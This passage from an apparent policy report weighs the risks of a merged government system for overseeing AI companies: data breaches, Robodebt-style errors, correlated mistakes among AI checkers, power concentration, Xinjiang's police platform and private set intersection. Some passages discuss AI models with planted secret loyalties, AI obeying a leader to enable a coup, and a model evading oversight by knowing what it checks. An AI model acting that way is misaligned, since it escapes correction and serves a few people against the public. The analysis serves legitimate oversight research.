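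German authorities seized a server that held the BlueLeaks files, but copies kept circulating through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that does not depend on any one server. An AI company's report about a user could leak as those files did, whether or not the suspicion was justified.

### What thieves learned by matching records

The US Office of Personnel Management kept background checks on people who had applied for security clearances. Applicants had to list relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. According to a 2016 report by the House oversight committee's majority staff, the office discovered one intruder in March 2014 and monitored that intruder for two months. Meanwhile, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials. The office expelled the first in May 2014 but did not find the second until April 2015.

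The office's director resigned, and in 2022 the government agreed to a $63 million settlement with victims. Money could not repair all the damage, because victims cannot change their fingerprints or family history the way they can change a stolen password.

The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn some officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. CIA officers often pose as diplomats. The stolen files contained background checks on real State Department employees, so the thieves, whom US officials suspected of working for China, could compare the files with a list of embassy staff and suspect anyone missing from the files. The same technique makes a merged oversight system useful, because joining two sets of records can reveal something that neither contains.

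### Wiretap systems and the people under surveillance

A 1994 US law requires phone companies to design their networks so that police with a court's permission can listen to calls. In 2024 Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several of these companies. They may have spent months inside the systems that handle wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

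CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement with the FBI that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted some private communications. Most victims of the interceptions were involved in government or politics. CISA said the hackers had also copied information about court-approved law enforcement requests.

Experts disagree about how far the wiretap law was to blame. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, argues that the hackers succeeded by exploiting the system the law had required. The FCC, the US communications regulator, puts more weight on poor maintenance. According to its *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the hackers got into at least eight US companies through publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

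Both explanations could be right. Known flaws may have let the hackers into the networks, where the wiretap systems were an unusually valuable target. As of January 2025, the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems were involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025).

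That month the FCC ruled that the 1994 law also obliged phone companies to secure their networks. In November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective. It relied instead on the companies' promises to repair outdated equipment faster and share more information about threats.

In February 2026 the FBI found an intruder in one of its surveillance systems. The system recorded whom the FBI's targets were in contact with, though not what they said. Hackers with suspected links to China had probably obtained the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The network also held personal details of people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could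 use such data to work out which of its agents the FBI was watching and cut ties with them. A merged oversight system would also contain a list of the AI users and companies that officials suspected.

### Whether banks stopped sharing

The closest parallel to a failure of AI supervision is a breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of the largest US banks. In February 2025, the OCC disclosed that someone had broken into its email system. Reporters later learned that the intruders had been reading messages from about 100 officials' accounts since mid-2023. Some messages discussed banks' financial condition, including information the OCC used in its examinations.

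JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reduced the information they sent the OCC electronically, according to press reports that April. OCC examiners who work inside large banks could still look at records there.

Two banks are not much evidence, and banks cannot refuse a supervisor's demands for long. But supervisors also depend on what people tell them voluntarily. An AI company that expected its secrets to leak could send only what the law required, or stop writing down its most embarrassing findings. A breach could leave the overseer less informed for years, even if the thieves never used the stolen data.

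### What a store of AI companies' secrets would be worth

The value of a central store to a thief would depend on how much officials copied into it. California's short incident reports would be of limited use. Bennett's list of evidence for supervisors covers much more, including models that do not refuse dangerous requests.

| What a thief takes | What the thief could do with it | Can the developer undo the damage? |
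|---|---|---|
| A full copy of a model | Run it privately, without filters or monitoring | No |
| Training methods | Build a rival model faster and more cheaply | No |
| Reports of unfixed weaknesses | Get dangerous help from the company's own service | Mostly, by fixing them |
| Names of suspected users | Warn, recruit or blackmail them | No |

A full copy of the system would probably be the most valuable thing to steal. A government that stole one would avoid the enormous cost of training it, and the developer could not cut that government off by closing its account, just as Anthropic could not shut down Mali's platform once it ran on local models.

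Today a thief who wants every frontier developer's secrets has to break into about five companies. With a central store, one attack might be enough. The thief could also compare the companies' test results to find which had the weakest protection against a particular kind of misuse. A person or AI model with information about what the oversight system checks for could evade it more easily.

### How Robodebt charged people who owed nothing

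Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm without being hacked. The government joined records that were often accurate, drew the wrong conclusion from them, and applied it automatically.

Australians on welfare reported their earnings every two weeks, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's pay. The tax office's records showed how much each employer had paid them over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015, the welfare agency used a computer to match the two sets of records. If the amounts differed, the agency asked the person to explain. When someone did not answer or could not find old payslips, the system divided the annual earnings equally among 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income in each one.

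Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while she is on benefits. The system makes this calculation:

13 fortnights × A$1,000 = A$13,000 a year

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

It therefore treats her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. If the rules (simplified here) reduce benefits by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, her supposed debt is

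(A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600.

She owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people claim welfare because their income is irregular.

Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. By early 2017 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Under the new system, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with documents several years old.

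In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

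### Why the correction took years

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The royal commission found that officials went ahead anyway and later misled the ombudsman, an independent watchdog investigating complaints.

People who challenged their debts could win without changing anything for others. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on a tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at his level. An appeal would have made the issue public, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method.

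Madeleine Masterton took the government to court in February 2019. The government then recalculated her debt as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. It conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and announced refunds in May 2020, almost five years after the scheme began. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Each Robodebt letter looked like a dispute about one person's payslips, and only the government could see how many people had received them. The government also had a financial reason not to look closely, because it had already counted the expected repayments in its budget. Unlike the Henan depositors with their red codes, Robodebt's victims had no visible sign to compare, though journalists and an online campaign began collecting their stories in late 2016.

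A modern AI could avoid Robodebt's particular mistake by reading payslips, noticing that someone had worked for only half the year, and asking about it. But a merged oversight system could make the same kind of mistake with different records. Suppose it matched everyone who asked a chatbot about viruses with a register of licensed laboratories, and flagged those who were not on it. Even if both records were accurate, the register might list only the person in charge of each laboratory, so the system would flag thousands of students and junior researchers. If AI companies automatically closed flagged accounts, all of these people could lose access on the same day.

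Better AI also would not have made the government act on warnings about Robodebt. Lawyers, a tribunal and many of the victims told the government that the scheme was wrong, but it continued the scheme anyway.

### When every checker misses the same case

The designers of a merged oversight system might try to prevent such failures by having several AI models check every case. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Sharing data, design or training can lead them to make the same mistakes, which are called correlated errors.

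Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three checkers miss the same 8% of dangerous cases, perhaps because the models were trained on the same texts, which never described that kind of danger. Each checker still misses 10%, the shared 8% and another 2% of its own. Those separate mistakes almost never coincide, so about 8% of dangerous cases get past all three. Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, the independent checkers would let 10 through, and these checkers would let through about 800.

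Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal whether they miss the same cases, because each would catch 90% either way. Officials would have to give all three the same cases and compare their misses. That would work only if the test included the kind of case that all three miss, and officials might have the same blind spot and leave it out.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this problem. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers therefore compared the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. A simplified version of the measure is

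(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

For example, if two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 95%, the measure is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A score of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The full measure also accounts for whether the models favour the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it.

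The researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the models being graded. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government that wanted the best available overseer might have to build it on a model from one of the companies it supervised. That overseer might then be too lenient with the company's other models.

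A second study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim and colleagues (2025), examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying checkers from three suppliers would therefore help less than it seems.

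People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software for the same task and ran each program on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent, because some parts of the task were harder to get right.

The two AI studies mostly used exam-style questions, which are quite different from deciding whether a company is hiding a failed safety test. Some of the shared mistakes may also have been errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every good model is marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed. The evidence is still strong enough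 that officials should not multiply error rates as if AI checkers made errors independently.

Merging the data adds another cause of correlated error. If three very different models all use the same central file, none of them can detect what the file leaves out. A company's staff might know about a failed test that nobody recorded, and an official who talked to them could learn of it. This is one reason to have several overseers with different sources of information.

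### The case for one well-defended store

A supporter of a merged system could reply that scattering records does not make them safe. Small agencies often cannot afford good security staff, while a central one could hire experts, monitor its network day and night and fix known flaws quickly. BlueLeaks supports this argument, because hundreds of organisations had trusted their data to one contractor's insecure software.

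Suppose ten agencies each hold a tenth of the records and each has a 10% chance of a breach every year. A central store with much better security has a 2% chance. For simplicity, assume that a breach exposes everything in the store:

| | Ten independent stores | Ten stores with one shared flaw | One strong store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any breach in a year | 65% | 10% | 2% |
| Average share of records lost per year | 10% | 10% | 2% |
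| Chance of losing everything in a year | 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 2% |

On these numbers, the central store is better on average, and better in every respect than ten stores with a shared flaw. BlueLeaks exposed roughly that second arrangement. Independent stores have many more small breaches but almost no chance of a total loss, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose everything at once. It is probably much worse for joined records, because the thief also gets the links between them. With the merged file, a thief can tell who wrote a company's chats, which may not be clear from the chats alone.

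The 2% is also hard to rely on. A larger store of data attracts more skilled attackers, including foreign governments that would not bother with a small police department's website. The US personnel office kept its files in a central store and had strong reasons to protect them, yet it missed an intruder for 11 months. Supporters would need to show that a new oversight agency could do much better, and to protect its security budget from later cuts.

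Supporters of merging the data also argue that scattered records have cost lives. The CIA's failure to put a future September 11 hijacker on a watchlist may have done so. A clearer case came in 2017, when a former member of the US Air Force shot and killed 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. A military court had convicted him of assaulting his wife and stepson, which made it illegal for him to buy a gun. But the Air Force never sent the conviction to the FBI database used to check gun buyers, so he passed the checks and bought his weapons from shops. In 2021 a federal judge held the government 60% responsible for the victims' losses.

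Both cases are good reasons to share important records, and Sutherland Springs also shows that a central database can save lives if agencies keep it up to date. But the CIA only needed to add a known suspect to a watchlist, and the Air Force only needed to report one man's conviction to a database with a narrow purpose. Neither needed to give the government a searchable copy of what everyone else had said or done.

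## Would one system concentrate power?

A merged oversight system that never leaked data or made a mistake could still be dangerous, because whoever ran it would gain power over AI companies and the public. Officials could punish companies they disliked, or learn before anyone else what new models can do. They could act against critics without needing many people to cooperate. The largest AI companies could also influence the system and use it to keep out rivals.

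### Punishing disfavoured companies

Suppose all five frontier developers have filed some incident reports late, and one of their chief executives has criticised the president. An official could open a case against that company alone. The company would struggle to challenge the case, because it did break the rule.

Officials can enforce rules selectively wherever they have discretion, but each agency sees only part of a company's affairs. Someone who wanted to hurt an AI company would have to persuade the tax office, the immigration authorities and the AI regulator separately. A merged system would remove that check, because one office could search all the data at once for a violation, including executives' tax returns and foreign employees' visas. This tactic would work best if the rules were so detailed that every company broke some of them, and if secrecy kept outsiders from comparing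 how officials treated different companies.

Governments can single out a company without merged data. Beraja, Kao and colleagues point out in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are vulnerable. They write that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, spent months in detention after angering the Communist Party. The authorities never confirmed a detention. There is better evidence that Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, and that they stopped the record share sale of his company Ant less than two weeks later. Regulators also had real concerns about Ant's lending, so it is hard to prove that they acted out of revenge.

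The Pentagon publicly labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company and the press could dispute the decision. An official with a merged system could quietly do similar harm, for example by keeping one company's new model under review for months longer than its rivals' models.

### Knowing about new models first

Officials who test models before release learn what the models can do before the public, the legislature or foreign governments do. That is largely the point of testing, but if only one office receives the results, it could also use them for its own ends. Suppose a company reports that its unreleased model can break into most phones. The office could delay the release on safety grounds while an intelligence agency used the model against journalists. Legislators could not object, because they would not know about this ability.

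Under a single system, there would no longer be several informed institutions to check power. An office could remove this check if it had early access to the models and could keep everyone else uninformed. It would not need state records or user data, so this could also happen under ordinary supervision.

The independence of the US agency that tests frontier models before release is now in question. The agency, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber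 Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier.

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. Some critics worry that the administration could politicize the center's decisions and alter or tone down its findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Others think working more closely with the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money than the $10 million it receives each year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

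The center was already weak. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It issued a statement about its AI task force and the study of AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

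None of these reports contains evidence that anyone changed a finding or hid a warning from Congress. A president has good reason to want technical advice quickly. But the new reporting line matters more because the center no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't compare them with what the White House says. An informal arrangement is also harder to challenge than a written order, because it may leave no document for Congress or a court to examine.

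### Acting against critics with few helpers

In September 1972, an aide to President Richard Nixon gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people connected with the campaign of Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. Four years later, Congress passed much stricter confidentiality rules for tax returns.

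A government that wants to harass thousands of critics normally needs many people to identify them, read their files and act on what they find. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. If an AI read the files and drafted the letters, fewer people could object. If the system could also close accounts or block permits automatically, a handful of officials might be enough, as they were when Henan's bank depositors tried to protest.

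Merging state and corporate data matters most when a government wants to punish people for what they say. The system has to connect a statement with the speaker's name, and then with something the government can take away, such as a permit or account. The government also needs weak courts, or enough secrecy that the victims never find out why they were punished.

### Xinjiang's police platform

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), probably the most thoroughly merged surveillance system that outsiders have studied in detail. Its main targets are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, about 13 million people. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officials to the platform.

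The platform combines data about people, flags those it treats as suspicious and sends their names to officials, who investigate and report back through the app. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) lists biometric and medical details, use of utilities, movements and digital communications among the data. The data also includes records of second-hand cars. Officials can add that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Some of the cameras that feed the platform use software meant to recognise Uyghurs.

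The data collection is sophisticated, but investigations cited by Sania and colleagues found that simple rules, rather than machine learning predictions, determined whom to detain. Using an unusual amount of electricity could be enough to get someone investigated.

According to leaked Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", and police detained another 706. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in political education camps.

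Xinjiang still needed a huge number of people to do this. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertisements for police and security jobs there in about a year from August 2016. The platform seems to have helped the government direct these workers more than replace them. The Communist Party had also decided on mass detention for political reasons, and Xinjiang had no independent courts or press to resist. The platform is therefore strong evidence of what a repressive government can do with merged data, but it only weakly supports the claim that merging data makes a government repressive.

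### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested statistically whether AI helps a government control the public. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government contracts. About a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. They found 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies.

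The study first tested whether unrest led police to buy more AI. In the quarter after an area had roughly 18 more episodes of unrest, its security agencies signed about 0.7 more AI contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. In standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, a rise of one in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 in AI purchases.

A growing economy might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also used the weather to test whether unrest led to purchases. Some combinations of rain, thunder and other conditions make unrest more likely, and police can't control the weather. When the researchers looked only at the unrest they could predict from the weather and from unrest elsewhere in China, the effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This makes it more likely that the unrest itself caused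 the purchases.

The second question was whether the technology then reduced unrest. Simply comparing areas would be misleading, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore checked whether the weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect in areas where police had already bought more AI. In an area with average past purchases, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In an area with purchases one standard deviation higher, the effect was

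0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69,

which is about a quarter less. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the worry that AI lets a government control people with fewer staff, although a smaller police force can still refuse an order.

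The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. In two of the four main versions of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Police did not buy AI at random, so areas with more of it may differ in ways the tests missed. The researchers also say they are not claiming AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Facial recognition identifies people in a crowd, while an AI that read chats might find them before they gathered. Nobody has measured whether that would deter more protests.

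### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that future advanced AI systems could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It does not present this as a finding about existing systems.

It starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed others to help them. In August 1991, for example, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, so their refusal would no longer stop a coup. They identify three dangers:

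- AI systems that openly obey one leader instead of the law
- AI systems with secret loyalties, which someone planted during development and which are hard to detect
- a small group with exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking or designing weapons

The argument depends most on AI replacing people who use force. That would require armed forces that rely heavily on machines, AI that carries out illegal orders, and opponents with no comparable AI. A merged oversight system would not provide soldiers, but it could show plotters which company had the most dangerous unreleased model and which officials were likely to resist. A leader who could use the same information to investigate opponents until they gave up might not need a coup.

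Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to put AI development into a single centralised project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. The same reasoning applies to the AI a government uses for oversight, since a secret loyalty in the one system that checked all the others would be especially hard to detect.

### How large companies could keep out rivals

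Large AI companies might welcome a system that smaller companies could not afford. If connecting to it cost every AI company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. This would weaken competition, leaving customers with fewer alternatives to a company they distrust. Lawmakers could avoid much of this harm by exempting small companies, as California does by limiting its reporting duties to large developers.

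Companies could also influence what the system looks for, especially if the government has few experts of its own and nobody else helps write the rules. When the administration announced that it would test frontier models before release, early reports said that a working group on oversight would include only government and industry. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* warns that this could formalise collaboration with the companies under evaluation while excluding independent researchers, labour representatives, state regulators and people affected by AI. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a precedent for such unequal influence, because exchanges could vote on how to run it but brokers could not.

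A company that supplied the overseer's AI might gain even more, because it would learn what the overseer looked for. Beraja and colleagues found that within two years of winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, facial-recognition companies in China had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

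The researchers found no sign that companies without such contracts suffered. This is somewhat reassuring, but they studied an industry with more than 7,800 companies. There are only about five frontier developers, so a contract that gave one of them inside knowledge of the overseer could do more damage to the others.

A company might also agree to report the government's critics in return for officials examining its rivals more strictly. Each side would then have a reason to keep quiet about what the other was doing.

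### Six systems compared

Keeping data apart does not by itself prevent abuse. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They divided each system's life into ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing and testing to current use, and looked for features that help governments act in authoritarian ways. Their sources included technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

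| System | Use | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|
| IJOP | Policing in Xinjiang | Arbitrary signs of suspicion can lead to detention |
| Sfera | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain protesters |
| Lavender | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target; Israel's military says they verify that targets meet legal criteria |
| Live facial recognition vans | Finding suspects in the UK | Police have wide discretion and no dedicated law limits them |
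| Flock Safety | Reading car number plates in the US | Users give vague reasons for their searches |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

The researchers call a system centralised if the executive branch controls it and it connects many data sources. By this definition, IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six. Few people inside such systems have the power to object, and the systems may fall outside formal oversight. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for example, exempts police and intelligence work. Moscow presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay, but by 2022 police had reportedly used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Some past protesters said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had begun.

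Flock Safety, a private company, runs the most fragmented system. It has cameras in more than 6,000 US cities, and the data belongs to the businesses, neighbourhoods and other customers that use them. Police are supposed to record why they search it, but the reasons they give are often too vague for an auditor to check. Informal sharing has let federal agencies get data that state law would otherwise keep from them. Nobody is clearly responsible for preventing abuse, and no single decision could shut the network down.

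Having one operator with one set of rules would make it clearer whom to blame, and a supporter of merging could cite Flock in support of this. But it would help only if a court, legislature or independent regulator could make the operator change. It is clear who operates IJOP, for example, but nobody in Xinjiang can overrule the operator.

Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is a more hopeful case. The city built the system itself, let outsiders evaluate it and disclosed the results of its pilot. Officials abandoned it after the tests showed that it was biased and performed worse than the existing process. It was the only one of the six that its operator had formally dismantled. But it was a small experiment, and a national government might be much less willing to abandon a system it had spent billions on.

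The study cannot establish whether centralised or fragmented systems are worse overall. Six cases are too few, and the researchers chose systems with enough public information in English. They also looked for features that enable authoritarian behaviour and left those that restrain it for later research. Still, their findings give reason not to assume that scattered data is safe.

### The case for giving the state access

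If governments could not see inside AI companies, a few unelected executives would keep powers such as deciding when to tell the police about a user and which military uses of their models to refuse. In the Pentagon dispute, Americans' protection from mass surveillance depended partly on what each company would accept.

Company leaders could also abuse their own models. Davidson and colleagues worry that an executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model that governments and armies then buy. Competition might not reveal it, because customers can't inspect how a company trained its model. A government without its own information would have to trust the company's assurances.

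Supervision can limit this power because officials can demand evidence and stop a dangerous release. Voters can remove a government and courts can order it to obey the law, while the public has no similar control over a company's board. Davidson and colleagues therefore call for more government oversight of frontier developers, with technical experts working for both the executive and the legislature. This is a strong argument for access, since officials can't hold a company to account without information about what it is doing.

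Whether it is also an argument for merging depends on what officials would need to detect each kind of abuse:

| Possible abuse by a company | Evidence that would help | Use of other records |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a secret loyalty in a model | Training data, access to the model, a record of who changed it | Very little |
| Using an unreleased model to cheat in financial markets | Logs of the company's own use, interviews with staff | Trading records, once officials suspect something |
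| Hiding a large training run | Records from compute providers | Electricity, customs and tax records about the company |
| Closing the accounts of its critics | The company's rules and a sample of its decisions | User data with names removed, or the records of people who complain |

State records could sometimes expose a data centre that a company hid from its supervisor, because the company might still have imported the chips and paid for the electricity. But officials could compare those records company by company, as City Z's education bureau did with tax payments and insurance premiums. None of the four abuses would require a permanent file on the people who use AI.

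Access can still concentrate power if only one office has it. If only the White House received the results of model tests, companies would face oversight, but neither Congress nor the public could tell whether the White House was using the results properly. Congress could require the testing center to send its findings to legislators and an independent inspector at the same time. This would increase the risk of leaks, but the recipients would need only a short report, not a copy of the model, to notice that the White House had ignored a warning.

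## Can AI be overseen without pooling the data?

Governments could do much of what a merged system would do while companies and agencies keep their own records. The hardest case is a person who splits a dangerous pathogen project among companies A, B and C. If that person gives all three the same phone number or payment card, the companies can find the overlap without showing anyone their customer lists. If the person uses different details each time, simple matching fails even if the data is pooled.

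### Matching customers without showing the lists

Company A could send company B the phone numbers of everyone it has banned, but that would expose people A had banned by mistake. Disguising the numbers with a public formula wouldn't help much, because anyone can apply the formula to every possible number and compare the results with the list. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) narrowed the world's plausible mobile numbers to about 63 billion in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*. A computer that tried a billion a second would get through them in about a minute.

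Private set intersection avoids this by adding secrets that the companies never share. In a common version, B finds out which of its customers A has banned:

1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each phone number into a large number.
2. B raises its customers' numbers to a secret power and sends the results to A.
3. A raises them to its own secret power and returns them in the same order. It also sends the numbers of its banned customers, raised only to A's power.
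4. B raises A's banned numbers to B's power and looks for values that appear in both lists.

This works because the order of the powers makes no difference: (x<sup>a</sup>)<sup>b</sup> = (x<sup>b</sup>)<sup>a</sup>. In a small example that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, the customer's number is 5, A's secret power is 3 and B's is 7.

B's customer: 5<sup>7</sup> → 17, then A computes 17<sup>3</sup> → 14

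A's banned user: 5<sup>3</sup> → 10, then B computes 10<sup>7</sup> → 14

Both end at 14, so B has a match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can practically work backwards from the disguised value. A learns how many customers B checked but not who they are, and B learns only the matches and the length of A's list.

Staff at B and C could then each review one customer's chats. If the chats fit what A had blocked, the companies could tell the authorities, who would check whether that one person worked in a licensed laboratory.

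The method is already in everyday use. Google's *Protect your accounts from data breaches with Password Checkup* (2019) describes a tool that compares a user's login with more than 4 billion leaked ones, without Google learning the login or the user seeing the leaked list.

### When no company has banned the person

Private matching can also help when each company has only a weak suspicion. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a method that reveals an item only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. The method is designed to detect cyberattacks, in which the same internet address often contacts several institutions.

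With a threshold of two, the method turns each item into a straight line through (0, 0), and each participant sends a central computer one point on the line. The line through two participants' points passes through (0, 0) if they hold the same item, and almost certainly misses it if they don't. For example, the points (1, 4) and (2, 8) match, but (1, 4) and (2, 14) don't. A threshold of three needs a curve that takes three points to determine. The participants choose the lines and curves with a secret key, so the central computer can't work out which item a point stands for.

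In a test with real network logs from 33 institutions, each with up to 144,045 addresses, the method took 170 seconds, while the previous best method would have taken days. But the Canadian programme that supplied the logs still collects them from its 106 members in readable form. The people who run such systems may keep pooling data long after they have a workable alternative.

Imagine that 100 million people use all three AI companies, and each company privately lists the 0.1% whose questions seem slightly worrying. If the lists were unrelated, the number of people on all three by chance would be

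100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Real lists would overlap far more, because a virologist is likely to ask every chatbot they use about viruses. Most matches would probably be biologists. Still, officials would be checking laboratory licences for a short list of people instead of holding everyone's chats.

### Where private matching leaks

A company can cheat by entering people who are not its customers. B could add journalists' phone numbers to its list to find out whether A had banned them. Arpaci and colleagues note that even versions designed to resist dishonest participants cannot prevent such false entries.

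WhatsApp tells users which of their contacts have accounts. Gegenhuber and colleagues used that feature to find 3.5 billion accounts by guessing phone numbers, at up to 7,000 a second in each session. WhatsApp did not use private set intersection, but that alone would not have stopped them, because users are supposed to learn whether a number matches. WhatsApp has since fixed its limits on how fast anyone can try numbers. AI companies would need similar limits, and an auditor to check that the people on each list were real customers.

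*Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a version that reveals only the number of matches. *AnonPSI* (2023) explains that this number can still expose someone. If B's list produces 12 matches, and 13 after B adds one person, B knows that this person is on A's list.

Matching records on several identifiers at once can leak more than matching on one. According to *PrivacyGo* (2025), one public method lets participants see the number of matches for every combination of identifiers. A phone number, payment card, device and network address make 15 combinations, and each count gives a curious company more information.

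*You Still See Me* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) objects more broadly that private matching still helps companies link personal data and make money from it. The mathematics hides everyone who doesn't match, but those who do may object as strongly as if the companies had swapped lists openly.

The method also cannot compare the meaning of what people say, so it misses a careful person who gives each company different details. A central store might still make it possible to link that person's accounts through similar wording or a data broker's records, but this would require analysing everyone's chats.

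### What companies share about child abuse

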